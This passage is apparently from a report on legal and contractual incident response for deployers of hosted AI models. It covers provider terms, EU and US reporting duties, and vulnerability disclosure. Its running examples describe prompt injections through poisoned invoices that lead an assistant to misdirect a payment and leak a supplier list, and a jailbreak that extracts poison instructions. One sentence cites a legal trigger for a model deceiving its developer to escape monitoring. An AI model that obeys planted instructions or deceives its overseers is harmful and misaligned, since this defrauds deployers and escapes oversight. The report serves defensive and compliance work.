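Under Anthropic's definition, this is very unlikely to be a breach. Nobody entered Anthropic's systems, and the disclosure happened on the firm's server with the firm's credentials. The firm could argue that Anthropic's security includes a model's resistance to injection, but the measures listed in the addendum include access controls, encryption and penetration testing of the systems that handle customer data, which suggests a narrower meaning.

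OpenAI's wording gives the firm a better case because it does not specify whose security must fail. OpenAI processed the supplier list when it passed through the model, and a failure of the firm's security led to the list's disclosure. OpenAI could answer that the definition covers only data OpenAI holds, and that the attacker received the firm's copy. That is probably the more natural reading of a contract about OpenAI's processing, though the text alone doesn't settle it.

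The result could depend on where the tool runs. If the data had left through a web tool on OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers, the disclosure would have come from the provider's own systems, and the firm's argument would be considerably stronger under both definitions. The parties could still disagree about whether a model's following planted instructions counts as a breach of security when every server worked as designed.

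Winning this argument would mainly give the firm a right to the provider's help, since it already knows about the leak. OpenAI promises reasonable assistance with the customer's legal duties after a personal data breach, and Anthropic promises to cooperate with the customer's investigation of a security breach. OpenAI also promises reasonable assistance with data protection duties in a separate clause that doesn't mention a breach. A deployer with an injection leak should cite that clause first to avoid the argument over definitions.

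The original €48,000 payment disclosed no personal data, so it would not count as a breach under either addendum. Neither would a leak of confidential prices or a staff discount code. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's security measures for customers (OpenAI, 2024) describes an incident plan for all events that compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its services, but OpenAI promises to notify the customer only of personal data breaches.

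### "Without undue delay" and 48 hours

OpenAI promises to notify customers of a personal data breach "without undue delay" after becoming aware of it, but sets no limit in hours. Its *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) are stricter, requiring suppliers to give written notice of an actual or suspected security incident without undue delay and within 48 hours.

| | Supplier to OpenAI | OpenAI to its customer | Anthropic to its customer |
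|---|---|---|---|
| Latest notice | 48 hours | No fixed limit | 48 hours |
| Suspected incidents | Included | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Information covered | All OpenAI data, personal or not | Personal data | Personal data |
| Help with the investigation | Audit logs on request | Reasonable assistance | Reasonable cooperation, with details of the breach |
| Cost of legally required notices | Supplier pays if it broke the security rules, up to the contract's cap | No specific promise in the addendum | No specific promise in the addendum |

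A provider has reasons to treat the two relationships differently. A supplier usually only has to work out whether OpenAI's data was involved, whereas OpenAI may have to check a very large number of customers to see whom to tell. "Without undue delay" could also require notice in less than 48 hours when the facts are clear. But the supplier terms keep that duty and add the 48-hour limit, which gives the party waiting a time after which the other side is plainly late.

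Anthropic also runs a large model service, and it promises its customers a 48-hour limit in standard terms that took effect in February 2025. That makes it harder to attribute the difference to the nature of the business. A deployer asking OpenAI for the same limit is asking for what a direct competitor already offers and OpenAI expects from others.

However, neither 48-hour limit would help the firm with a wrong payment, because each starts when the company holding the data becomes aware of a breach. The provider has no similar deadline for answering a customer who reports a model failure.

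### What the standard terms leave with the deployer

The firm would probably struggle to recover its €48,000 under Anthropic's or OpenAI's standard terms. Anthropic's terms make the customer responsible for evaluating outputs and deciding where human review is needed, and they provide the service "as is". The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement makes the customer solely responsible for its use of outputs. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI warrants that its services will materially match their documentation, but a wrong account number in a correctly formatted payment request would probably not breach that warranty. A newer OpenAI agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, so customers should check these clauses against the version they accepted.

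Both companies cap even a successful claim, with some exceptions, at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the firm spends €300 a month on the model, the most it could recover is €3,600, or 7.5% of its €48,000 loss. It would have to spend €4,000 a month for the cap to cover the full loss. Both companies also exclude many indirect losses, such as lost profits. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lifts that exclusion if OpenAI breaks its security commitments, but the cap normally still applies.

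Some of the customer's obligations have no such cap. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims related to the customer's application. Anthropic's terms impose a similar duty for claims related to the customer's inputs, and a poisoned invoice is an input. So if the supplier who never received the money sued the model provider, the firm might have to pay for the provider's defence. The providers accept uncapped duties too, but mainly for claims that their services infringe intellectual property.

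Reporting an incident can also lead to a suspension. OpenAI may limit or suspend a customer's access to prevent or end a "Security Emergency", which includes customer use that creates a credible risk of harm. A hijacked payment agent plausibly qualifies. OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to give notice, keep the suspension narrow and restore access once it has verified a fix, but it may act without notice where necessary. Anthropic may suspend access over an attack on its services, a breach of its rules, a legal prohibition or a material increase in its costs, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. Under those terms, a customer that lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026 would have had no claim for lost business.

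This is a reason to prepare a fallback before calling, but the deployer should still call, because the provider may notice the misuse on its own and won't know what steps the deployer has already taken. In its first message, the deployer should state what it has contained, which user or key was involved, and which parts of its service people depend on.

Uptime commitments are firmer, but they cover outages rather than model misbehavior. OpenAI's Scale Tier, which lets enterprise customers buy capacity for one model snapshot in advance, has a 99.9% uptime commitment. Over 30 days, that allows about 43 minutes of downtime, more than the 30-minute API disruption of March 2026. Scale Tier applies to models released before GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* replaces it for later ones.

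Microsoft's uptime promise for OpenAI's models on Azure measures only whether the endpoint answered, according to Redress Compliance (2026), a consultancy that sells advice on negotiating such contracts. If uptime falls below 99.9%, Microsoft credits 10% of the month's charge, or €30 on a €300 bill. A service that answers every request promptly but badly, as some of Anthropic's servers did in August 2025, would still have perfect uptime.

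Customers get longer notice when a provider retires a model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires it to move faster. Microsoft sets the retirement date of a generally available model at 18 months after launch, but may retire it earlier over security or compliance problems. A serious model failure could trigger these exceptions, so a deployer may lose the long notice while it is responding to an incident.

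Changes in behaviour are harder to anticipate. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI promises to email customers when an update materially reduces what the services can do, and customers then have five business days to choose to leave. An update that makes a model more flattering, or slightly more likely to accept an invoice as genuine, may remove no function and so not trigger the email.

### What the law requires of the provider

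Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. OpenAI and Anthropic are usually processors for their business customers. Article 33(2) requires a processor to notify the controller of a personal data breach without undue delay after becoming aware of it. OpenAI's wording therefore repeats the legal minimum, while Anthropic's adds a time limit. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, recommended in its 2021 guidelines on controllers and processors that contracts set a specific time for notification, such as a number of hours, and name a contact point.

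Article 28(3)(f) may be more useful to the firm whose supplier list leaked. It requires the contract to make the processor help the controller meet its own security and breach duties, taking into account the nature of the processing and the information the processor has. Those duties can arise from a leak on the controller's own server, so the firm can argue that the provider should look up the relevant calls even though nobody broke into the provider's systems. The argument works only where personal data is involved, and a provider that has already deleted the calls can fairly answer that it has nothing to look up.

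Banks, insurers and other financial companies in the EU have a stronger claim to a supplier's help. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Article 30 requires their contracts for information and communications technology (ICT) services to oblige the supplier to assist when an ICT incident related to its service occurs, either free or at a price agreed in advance. A hosted model supplied continuously over an API very probably counts as such a service.

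This wording avoids much of the trouble with the data processing addenda. The incident must relate to the supplier's service, but it need not involve a failure of the supplier's own security or a leak of personal data. A bank whose assistant followed malicious instructions planted in a document would have a good argument for help. Its claim would be less certain if the assistant misread an invoice and no attacker was involved, because DORA's definition of an ICT-related incident requires an event that compromises the security of network and information systems.

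For services that support critical or important functions, Article 30 also requires precise performance targets and notice of developments that could materially affect the supplier's ability to meet them. DORA makes the financial company responsible for obtaining these terms. A bank needs an addendum to the ordinary online terms quoted above, because the help they promise with incidents centres on personal data. If the bank buys the model from a cloud platform, the platform owes the assistance, and the bank should check that the platform can get help from the model's maker. DORA doesn't entitle the accounts firm to any of this unless the firm is itself a financial company.

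The EU's AI Act deals more with information than with emergencies. Article 53(1)(b) requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build the models into their own AI systems, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations, and cover matters such as acceptable uses and how the model interacts with other software. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

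The accounts firm built its own assistant, so it is probably a "provider" of an AI system under the Act and entitled to these documents. An office that bought a finished helpdesk product is usually only a "deployer" in the Act's sense, and the documents go to its vendor. A model's provider is exempt from this duty if the model is released under a free and open-source licence, unless it poses systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

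The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way of showing compliance. Companies that sign its transparency chapter commit to publishing a contact for downstream developers and to supplying further necessary information within 14 days of a request, except in unusual circumstances. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed. Two weeks is acceptable for learning about a documented limitation after an incident, but much too long when a deployer is trying to contain the incident. Article 53 does not require providers to trace a call, preserve a log or answer a deployer at night.

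### Clauses worth asking for

The most valuable change is a definition of an incident that includes model failures. A deployer could propose something like this: "A Model Incident is an event in which output from the Services causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, harm or an unauthorised action, whether or not either party's security has failed." With that in place, other clauses can refer to it:

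- The provider names a contact who is available at all hours, and a person responds to a serious Model Incident within an agreed time, perhaps one hour.
- On request, the provider preserves the records connected with listed request identifiers until the investigation ends.
- The provider searches the traffic it can lawfully inspect for the attack, and tells the deployer whether it found related calls in the deployer's own account.
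- The provider gives notice of actual and suspected security incidents within 48 hours, whether or not they involve personal data.
- The provider announces changes to a model, filter or server configuration that could materially affect behaviour, and supplies a change log during an investigation.
- Before suspending the service, the provider calls the named contact, unless the delay would itself cause serious harm.
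- The deployer may share the provider's findings with authorities, insurers and people harmed by the incident.
- A cloud platform or application vendor obtains equivalent help from the model's maker and passes it on.

Several of these have a precedent in OpenAI's terms for its own suppliers. Besides the 48-hour notice, suppliers must provide audit logs on request, give advance notice of material changes that could affect OpenAI's data, and identify their critical sub-suppliers if asked. OpenAI also controls the timing and content of incident notices. A deployer could reasonably ask for the same control over what the provider tells the deployer's customers.

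Whether these clauses are binding can depend on which document contains them. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement, terms that a customer adds to a purchase order are void, but a signed order form takes precedence over the standard agreement. Later updates to the agreement generally don't apply to order forms that both sides have already signed. Anthropic can change its standard terms by posting a new version, which takes effect after 30 days, and any other amendment needs both parties' signatures. An emailed assurance from a salesperson may therefore have very little legal force.

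Most small customers will only ever sign the standard form, because a provider has little reason to negotiate with a firm that pays €300 a month. Providers also have a fair reason to refuse better terms, since an on-call engineer for each such customer would cost far more than the customer pays, and unlimited liability for every payment an assistant makes would raise the price for everyone. A bank that spends millions, or that legally cannot buy without a DORA addendum, has a much better chance of negotiating.

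A small deployer can still ask first for the clauses that are easiest for the provider to meet, such as preserving a few identified records rather than guaranteeing that an engineer will respond within an hour. It can also compare providers' standard terms before choosing one, or buy through a cloud platform whose paid support plan includes a response time. If it uses a vendor's software, the vendor may have enough customers to obtain terms that no single customer could get alone.

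If none of this works, the firm has to plan on getting no timely help. It can at least test the channel on an ordinary weekday by opening a support case about a harmless failed call, quoting the request identifier, and timing how long a person takes to reply.

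## Which incidents must be reported to authorities, by whom and by when?

Some laws give a deployer only 24 hours to report an incident to an authority. Its model provider may take days to answer a support case, and waiting for that answer usually doesn't extend the deadline. Whether the deployer has to report at all depends on the harm, the country and the kind of organisation. These laws rarely mention prompt injections or jailbreaks, so a responder has to work out which legal category the incident fits.

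The table lists the main EU and US duties. Legislators are still revising several of them, so a responder should check the current text before relying on a deadline.

| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller, usually the deployer | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | Controller becomes aware | 72 hours, where feasible | Data protection authority | Yes |
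| NIS2, Article 23 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as health, energy and cloud computing | Incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Organisation becomes aware | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that | National cyber response team or authority | Yes, through national laws |
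| DORA, Article 19 | Banks, insurers and other financial companies | Major ICT-related incident | Awareness, then classification as major | 4 hours after classification and normally within 24 hours of awareness; later updates | Financial supervisor | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer of software or connected devices | Flaw that attackers are exploiting, or severe security incident | Manufacturer becomes aware | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report later | National cyber response team and the EU agency ENISA | Yes, since 11 September 2026 |
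| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | US-listed companies | Material cybersecurity incident | Company decides the incident is material | Four business days | SEC, in a public filing | Yes |
| CIRCIA | US critical infrastructure operators | Covered cyber incident; ransom payment | Reasonable belief; payment | 72 hours; 24 hours | CISA | No final rule by 4 September 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk AI system | Serious incident | Deployer identifies it | Immediately | The system's provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authority | No; from December 2027 or August 2028 |
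| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Serious incident | Provider or, where applicable, deployer becomes aware | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office | Formally yes, but probably without effect until December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Not specified | Without undue delay | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Yes |
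| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Model providers that signed the safety chapter | Serious incident | Provider becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Yes, but voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | Developer discovers it | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | Yes |
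| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incident defined much as in California | Developer determines, or reasonably believes, that it happened | 72 hours | State AI oversight office | No; from 1 January 2027 |

### Duties that usually fall on the deployer

The GDPR has the widest reach, because it covers almost any organisation that handles personal data in the EU. It defines a personal data breach in much the same terms as OpenAI's addendum, so an accidental deletion can count. A deployer that lacks some facts after 72 hours can send what it has and add the rest in stages. It must keep an internal record even of breaches too minor to report, and it must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

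In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting reports to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. That proposal is separate from the AI amendments the EU adopted in July 2026, so a deployer should keep to 72 hours unless it has confirmed a change.

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, covers hospitals, power companies and many other essential services. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, so a malfunction can count as one. The directive probably doesn't cover the accounts firm, because ordinary bookkeeping isn't among the listed sectors.

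DORA, the financial sector's counterpart, requires reports only of major incidents. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists several of the thresholds supervisors use: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours' duration, at least two EU countries affected, or a financial impact above €100,000. Passing one threshold isn't always enough. If a bank's assistant sent a single wrong payment of €48,000, the incident would fall below the financial threshold. But DORA also requires firms to add together related incidents with the same root cause, so three such payments caused by one poisoned template could exceed it.

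The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The rule covers "unauthorized" events in systems the company owns or uses, and the SEC said when adopting it that an accident can qualify. The rule may therefore cover failures of a rented model, though few model failures at a large company would be material.

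CIRCIA, the US law on reporting attacks against critical infrastructure, was passed in 2022 but still needs a final rule to take effect. CISA postponed the rule to May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026*, 2025). It missed that date and held town halls in June to gather more comments. The rule was still unpublished on 4 September (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026).

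### From a high-risk system's deployer to its provider

The AI Act has its own definition of a serious incident, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in a marked-up copy of the law. An event or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it causes any of these, whether directly or not:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
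- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU legal obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Suppose a recruiter uses a CV-screening tool that a software vendor built on Claude, and the tool starts rejecting applicants because of their ethnic origin. The Act classifies recruitment as a high-risk use, and such discrimination infringes a fundamental right. The recruiter is the deployer, the vendor is the provider of the AI system because it sells the tool under its own name, and Anthropic is the provider of the general-purpose model.

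Under Article 26(5), the recruiter must immediately inform the vendor, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI products. The vendor must investigate and make its own report under Article 73. If the recruiter can't reach the vendor, Article 73 applies to the recruiter instead, with any necessary changes. Anthropic is not part of this process, so a recruiter that informed only Anthropic would have informed the wrong provider.

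The vendor may still need Anthropic's help to find the cause. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement in which the supplier of a component promises to provide the information, technical access and other assistance the vendor needs to comply with the Act. Under the 2026 amendments, breaching this duty can lead to a fine.

The roles change if the recruiter skips the vendor and asks ChatGPT to rank the applicants. OpenAI made both the model and the product, but probably did not intend the product as a recruitment system. Under Article 25(1), an organisation that changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's obligations. The recruiter could then have to file the Article 73 report itself.

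### Is Article 73 in force?

Under the original AI Act, Article 73 was to apply from 2 August 2026, along with most of the rules for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act but postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set the main duties of their providers and deployers. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

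Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. The most natural reading is that Article 73 binds no one before December 2027. A regulator could argue otherwise, since lawmakers edited the surrounding articles but did not change this one's date. Article 26(5) clearly does not apply yet, because it is in one of the postponed sections.

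The Omnibus exempts high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III begins to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A CV-screening tool that went on sale in 2025 might therefore never come under Article 73. Replacing its foundation model could well count as a significant change, though the Omnibus does not address that case. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

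The Omnibus also changes who receives some reports. If the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the high-risk system, it normally reports to the European Commission's AI Office, which passes the report to the national authority. Exceptions apply to certain uses, including policing and financial services. A vendor that builds on someone else's model still reports to the national authority, unless its system is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

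Organisations preparing for Article 73 have only draft guidance. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the Commission opened a consultation on it in September 2025 and had not published a final version by this summer. Only a few countries, among them Ireland, Italy and Latvia, had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* says that, under the draft, banks and other companies covered by DORA would have to file an extra AI Act report only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions.

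### What the model's maker must report

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to track and document serious incidents, and to report them and possible corrective measures without undue delay. The Omnibus left this duty in place. The duty has the same start dates as the documentation duty in Article 53, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

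The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A provider that follows it sends a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model's weights), ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The provider then updates the authorities at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. In November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), the form corresponds to the Code's list of required information.

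California's threshold is much higher. SB 53 covers companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and most of the critical safety incidents they must report involve physical harm or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Gomez and colleagues point out that even theft of a model's weights is reportable only if harm follows. Harm is not required when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act uses similar concepts but sets a shorter deadline.

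### Three failures and the reports they require

**An injection leaks personal data.** If the accounts assistant emails the supplier list to the attacker, the attacker could use the bank details in it for fraud, so the firm should notify its data protection authority within 72 hours. It may also have to warn the suppliers. If the firm were a bank or a listed company, DORA or the SEC rule could apply too, depending on the scale.

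It is less clear whether the model provider must report. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so on a literal reading the leak could be a serious incident under Article 55 if someone had infringed the GDPR's security rules. Gomez and colleagues object that a developer can't use this trigger until somebody has mapped all the relevant obligations and turned them into signs the developer can observe in its own data. A provider is unlikely to report one leaked supplier list, particularly if it never learns whose data the list contained. SB 53 would not apply.

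**A jailbreak yields dangerous instructions.** A customer persuades a retailer's chatbot to explain how to make a poison. The retailer's systems keep working, no personal data leaks and nobody is hurt. None of the laws in the table requires the retailer to report this. The model provider has no duty to report it either, because the AI Act's definition requires actual harm and SB 53 requires far greater harm. The retailer can still tell the provider and, if the customer seems likely to use the instructions, the police.

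If the customer then kills someone with the poison, a provider that follows the Code has ten days to report after learning that its model was involved. A single death would still fall below SB 53's catastrophic threshold. The retailer would not have to report under the AI Act, because a shopping assistant is not a high-risk system.

Waiting for harm is risky when the harm could be very large. Gomez and colleagues contrast these laws with the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even one case of smallpox. They propose eight criteria for escalating an AI incident internationally, including one that triggers escalation immediately if an AI system helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They tried the criteria on ten incidents, and five led to escalation, two to a lower-level alert and three to no action. One of the three that led to no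 action was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, so the criteria may not catch every near miss of this kind either.

Suppose a hospital's booking agent mistakes 2,000 appointments for duplicates and deletes them through a tool call. If staff restore them from a backup 20 minutes later and nobody misses treatment, the hospital has probably had a minor personal data breach, which it should record internally but need not report. If there is no backup and patients miss treatment, GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline applies. NIS2's 24-hour warning also applies if the disruption is severe.

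The booking agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, although software that prioritises emergency patients is. The hospital would therefore have no duty to report under Article 26(5), even after 2027. If a patient died because the agent deleted an appointment, the model's maker could have to report the incident under Article 55. If an agent at a small engineering firm deleted a parts catalogue with no personal data, nobody would have to report it.

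None of these laws requires the accounts firm to report the original €48,000 payment either. The payment disclosed no personal data, the firm is not a financial company or an essential service, and paying invoices is not a high-risk use. The firm should still call its bank at once to try to recover the money.

### When does a deployer count as aware?

Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a controller is aware of a breach once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a first warning, the controller may investigate briefly before the 72-hour reporting period begins, but it can't postpone the deadline by failing to investigate.

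Suppose the accounts firm finds the stolen supplier list in its outgoing mail at 9am on Monday. It is then aware of the leak, even if only the model provider's logs could show why the assistant sent the list, so the deadline for reporting is 9am on Thursday. If the provider doesn't reply until Friday, the firm should already have reported the leak, described the cause as unknown and promised an update.

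The result can be different when only the provider has evidence of the leak. Suppose the assistant sent the list through a web tool on the provider's servers, and the firm has seen only an oddly worded summary. The firm asks the provider on Monday, and on Wednesday the provider confirms that the list went out. The 72 hours probably start on Wednesday, because until then the firm had only a suspicion. To defend that start date, the firm must show that it asked promptly and checked its own records while it waited. A provider acting as the firm's processor must also notify the firm without undue delay, but under the Board's guidelines the provider's knowledge does not count as the firm's until the provider passes it on.

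DORA gives a bank less time to wait for an explanation. The bank normally has to report an incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it if it classifies the incident as major in that time. If it classifies the incident as major later, it has four hours from then. It can do this without the provider's diagnosis, using its own information, such as the number of clients affected.

The provider's reporting deadline may depend on when the deployer learned of the incident. RGPD's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* requires a report immediately after the provider establishes a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. If a recruiter deploying the system discovered discrimination on 1 March 2028 and told the provider on 12 March, the provider might have only until 16 March. But "where applicable"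 may refer only to a deployer that is reporting because it could not reach the provider, which would give the provider until 27 March. The deployer can avoid this dispute by informing the provider the same day. Missing logs can delay proof of the causal link, but they don't extend the 15-day limit under either reading.

A model provider's reporting deadline may start when a deployer tells it about an incident. A provider that cannot see calls to its model on Amazon Bedrock won't learn of the model's part in an incident unless someone tells it. Under the Code, signatories should give downstream developers, users and others clear channels for reporting serious incidents. A deployer that believes someone has suffered one of the listed harms should use the words "serious incident" and name the harm in its first message, so that a support agent is less likely to file it as a complaint about quality.

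### Does anyone have to warn the other deployers?

If a poisoned invoice works against one company's assistant, it will probably work against other companies' assistants too. Most of the laws in the table do not require the model provider to warn those companies. Under the GDPR, a processor notifies only the customers whose data the breach affected. The provider reports to the AI Office under Article 55 and to the state under SB 53. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system, but the warning goes to the authorities. They could alert other companies, though probably not during the first hours of an attack.

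Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that finds its high-risk system doesn't comply with the Act must correct it and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. The CV-screening vendor would therefore have to tell its other customers, but this duty is also postponed until December 2027. The duty doesn't extend to the maker of the model, which may supply hundreds of vendors.

NIS2 is one of two cybersecurity laws that might apply to the model provider today. It requires a covered organisation to tell customers about a significant cyber threat that could affect them and what they can do about it. It covers cloud computing services, defined broadly as remote access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources. A hosted model arguably fits that definition, though a provider could argue that it sells text and predictions rather than computing resources. Even if NIS2 applies,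 one malicious invoice might not be a significant threat.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to inform affected users, and where appropriate all users, once they know that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. A coding agent or browser that customers install is very likely a product under this law, together with the servers it depends on, but a model sold only through an API probably isn't. A case like EchoLeak would not trigger the duty, because researchers found the flaw before there was any known victim. It is also unclear whether a model's general susceptibility to injection counts as a "vulnerability" of the product.

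A deployer therefore can't count on a legal right to be warned about an attack on somebody else. The most developed voluntary system also leaves deployers out. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks and adversarial inputs), threats and dangerous capabilities. The pilot's six participants are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In its brief of 12 May 2026, the Forum says the first year led to concrete safety improvements but gives no examples or numbers. It plans to add other frontier AI companies and explore sharing with governments. If the accounts firm reported an attack to one of the six, the other five could in principle learn of it through this channel, but a second accounts firm would benefit only if its provider then blocked the attack.

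### What providers say about reporting to governments

As of late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, had found no public framework for reporting serious incidents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The companies may have had internal frameworks, and public disclosure has probably improved since January 2026, when SB 53 began requiring large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

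Most of the promises the Institute found concern what a model can do. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing severe risks, Anthropic promised to notify a US government entity if a model needed protections above the company's second safety level. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026, so the promise may no longer stand. Google DeepMind said it "aims" to share information with authorities if a model reaches a capability level that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Neither promise would cover a hijacked payment agent running on a model that its provider considers safe.

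OpenAI told the Institute that it had formal incident plans, on-call staff and the ability to roll back a model worldwide. The published part of its answer doesn't mention notifying a government. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it had a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies about particular risks and had tested its ability to roll back a model within 12 hours. Chinese rules from 2023 already require providers of generative AI services to report unlawful content and user misuse. All these answers are self-reported.

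The Frontier Model Forum accepts mandatory reporting in principle but wants it to be narrow. In its brief, it calls for precise definitions tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm, because broad ones would hide important reports among trivial ones. It wants companies to share minor incidents and near misses voluntarily, and argues that sharing should not trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. The Forum also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they are set as though the root cause were already known.

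The Forum's members would have to file some of these reports, so they have an interest in keeping the duty small. Their warning about deadlines is also weaker than it looks, because the GDPR and Article 73 both accept an incomplete first report. The point about volume is more serious, because an authority that received every successful jailbreak could not read them all. But Gomez and colleagues give reason to think the present triggers are already too narrow for some harms. For example, SB 53 has no rule for adding up many small incidents with a common cause. Their evidence is a paper exercise on ten selected cases, so it can't show how often the triggers miss such harms. If 300 firms each lost €48,000 to the same poisoned invoice, the total would be €14.4 million, and no firm outside the financial sector would necessarily have to report its loss to any of these authorities.

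## How long have disclosure and response taken in practice?

If 300 firms received the same poisoned invoice, they might be warned even if no law required it, because security researchers practise coordinated disclosure. The finder of a flaw tells the responsible company privately and publishes the details after a fix or an agreed delay. The practice developed for ordinary software, where one company usually owns the faulty code and can release a repaired version. It has worked fairly well for products built on foundation models, but less well for weaknesses in the models themselves.

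### The 90-day custom and the CVE number

Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, sets the best-known disclosure deadline. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to release a patch, after which the team publishes the details of the flaw even if no patch exists. If the vendor meets the deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days so users can install the patch. A vendor that is nearly finished can ask for 14 extra days. If attackers are already using the flaw against real users, the vendor has seven days instead of 90. The seven-day deadline is the closer comparison for the accounts firm, because the invoice has already cost it €48,000.

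Ninety days is a long time to depend on a faulty product without knowing about the flaw. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, that it has made the report (Willis, 2025). The notice names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date when the 90 days end. A similar notice about a foundation model could prompt deployers to restrict what their agents may do until a fix arrives.

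A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one publicly catalogued vulnerability, so that people discussing, scanning for or patching it know they mean the same one. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* describes CVE as a voluntary, international effort. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities issue the numbers, and a software company can be the authority for its own products.

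A typical CVE record names a product and the versions affected. The Luxembourg response centre CIRCL lists 29 CVE records that cite the standard category for prompt injection. The newest, from November 2026, concerns a chat assistant in the application OpsTree REMS, versions up to 1.0.0. A hosted model is harder to describe this way because its provider can change the filters or the server software without changing the model's name. A customer therefore can't tell from a version number whether a fix has arrived.

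People in the field also disagree about whether a model's susceptibility to manipulation should have a CVE number. At the CVE Board (2025) meeting of 1 October, the programme's AI working group presented a draft playbook on when flaws in AI systems should get one. The group said most issues arise in the applications that use models rather than in the models. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues that CVE numbers should generally go to applications and frameworks. It regards susceptibility to adversarial inputs as a statistical property of models that developers have to allow for when designing applications.

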